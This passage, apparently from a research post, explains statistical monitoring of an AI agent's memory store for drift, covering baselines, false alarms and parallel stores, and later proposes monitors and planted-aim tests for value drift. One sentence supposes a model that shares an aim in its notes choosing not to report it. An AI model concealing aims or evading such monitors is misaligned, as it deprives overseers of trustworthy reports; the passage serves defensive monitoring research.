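Repeating the questions reduces the part of the remaining uncertainty that comes from randomness in each answer. If that randomness accounts for half of the variance in the first case, collecting ten answers to each question in each condition lowers the standard error from 3.6 to 2.7 points. More repetitions can't lower it below 2.5, because the 100 questions are only a sample of what customers might ask. If the developer cares only about these 100, ten answers to each lower the standard error to 0.8.

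Repeating the test on one store also can't show whether the consolidation method is at fault or that store was just unlucky. Finding out requires several stores built separately from the same starting notes. Grading errors can make a real difference look smaller. The grades from Al-Tawaha and colleagues' automated judge matched people's about 91% of the time. If the other 9% were random mistakes, a true difference of 10 points would appear as about 8.

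### Slow trends and parallel stores

Suppose the store makes answers worse by 1 point a month. If each comparison has a standard error of 2.7 points, a developer who compares each month's store with the previous one will almost never see anything unusual. Compared with the original store, the drop after a year is 12 points, more than four standard errors. Developers therefore need to keep the first snapshot and the original questions as a fixed baseline.

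The developer should also rerun the agent without the store each time. The agent's weights are frozen, so these results should vary only by chance. If they shift more than that, the cause is something other than the store, such as a new model version or a changed grader.

Frequent checks cause false alarms. With twelve independent checks a year and an alarm at two standard errors, a store that hasn't changed would trigger at least one false alarm in about 43% of years. Raising the threshold to three standard errors cuts that to 3%, but a decline of 1 point a month would then take about nine months to reach it. Asking more questions per check would shorten the delay, but each monthly check in this example already requires collecting and grading 2,000 answers.

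Comparing parallel stores can reveal problems that no prepared question covers. If one of five stores has a strange rule about refunds and the other four don't, someone should look at it. This check fails when all five drift in the same direction, as they would if the model's own habits caused the change. Test chains that start from deliberately different notes can reveal this shared pull before it affects the working stores. They are worth running again whenever the developer changes the model or the consolidation instructions.

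To detect drift in values, Redwood suggests repeating alignment tests throughout deployment, which is hard to sustain because the people who run them are often busy with the next model. An easier addition is to have a second copy of the model watch the agent without reading its memory. Ideas in the notes can't influence that copy through the store, but the copy may miss a harmful action because it lacks the background. Developers can also ask the model to look for worrying patterns in the store, or count how often instances refer to each note. The count is harder to evade, since a model that has come to share an aim in the notes may choose not to report it.

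A 2026 proposal describes a way to test how readily ideas spread before a model is released. Researchers would set up realistic groups of agents that run businesses, review papers or write code together, have one agent introduce a phrase, an opinion or a false claim, and track how far it spreads. Redwood similarly suggests planting unwanted aims in artificial memory stores. Both tests would be more informative if researchers also planted a meaningless phrase as a control, because agents may copy almost anything they read. The model is especially prone to spreading a false claim only if the claim spreads further than the meaningless phrase, and a large difference would be a warning about the model, whichever store it uses.
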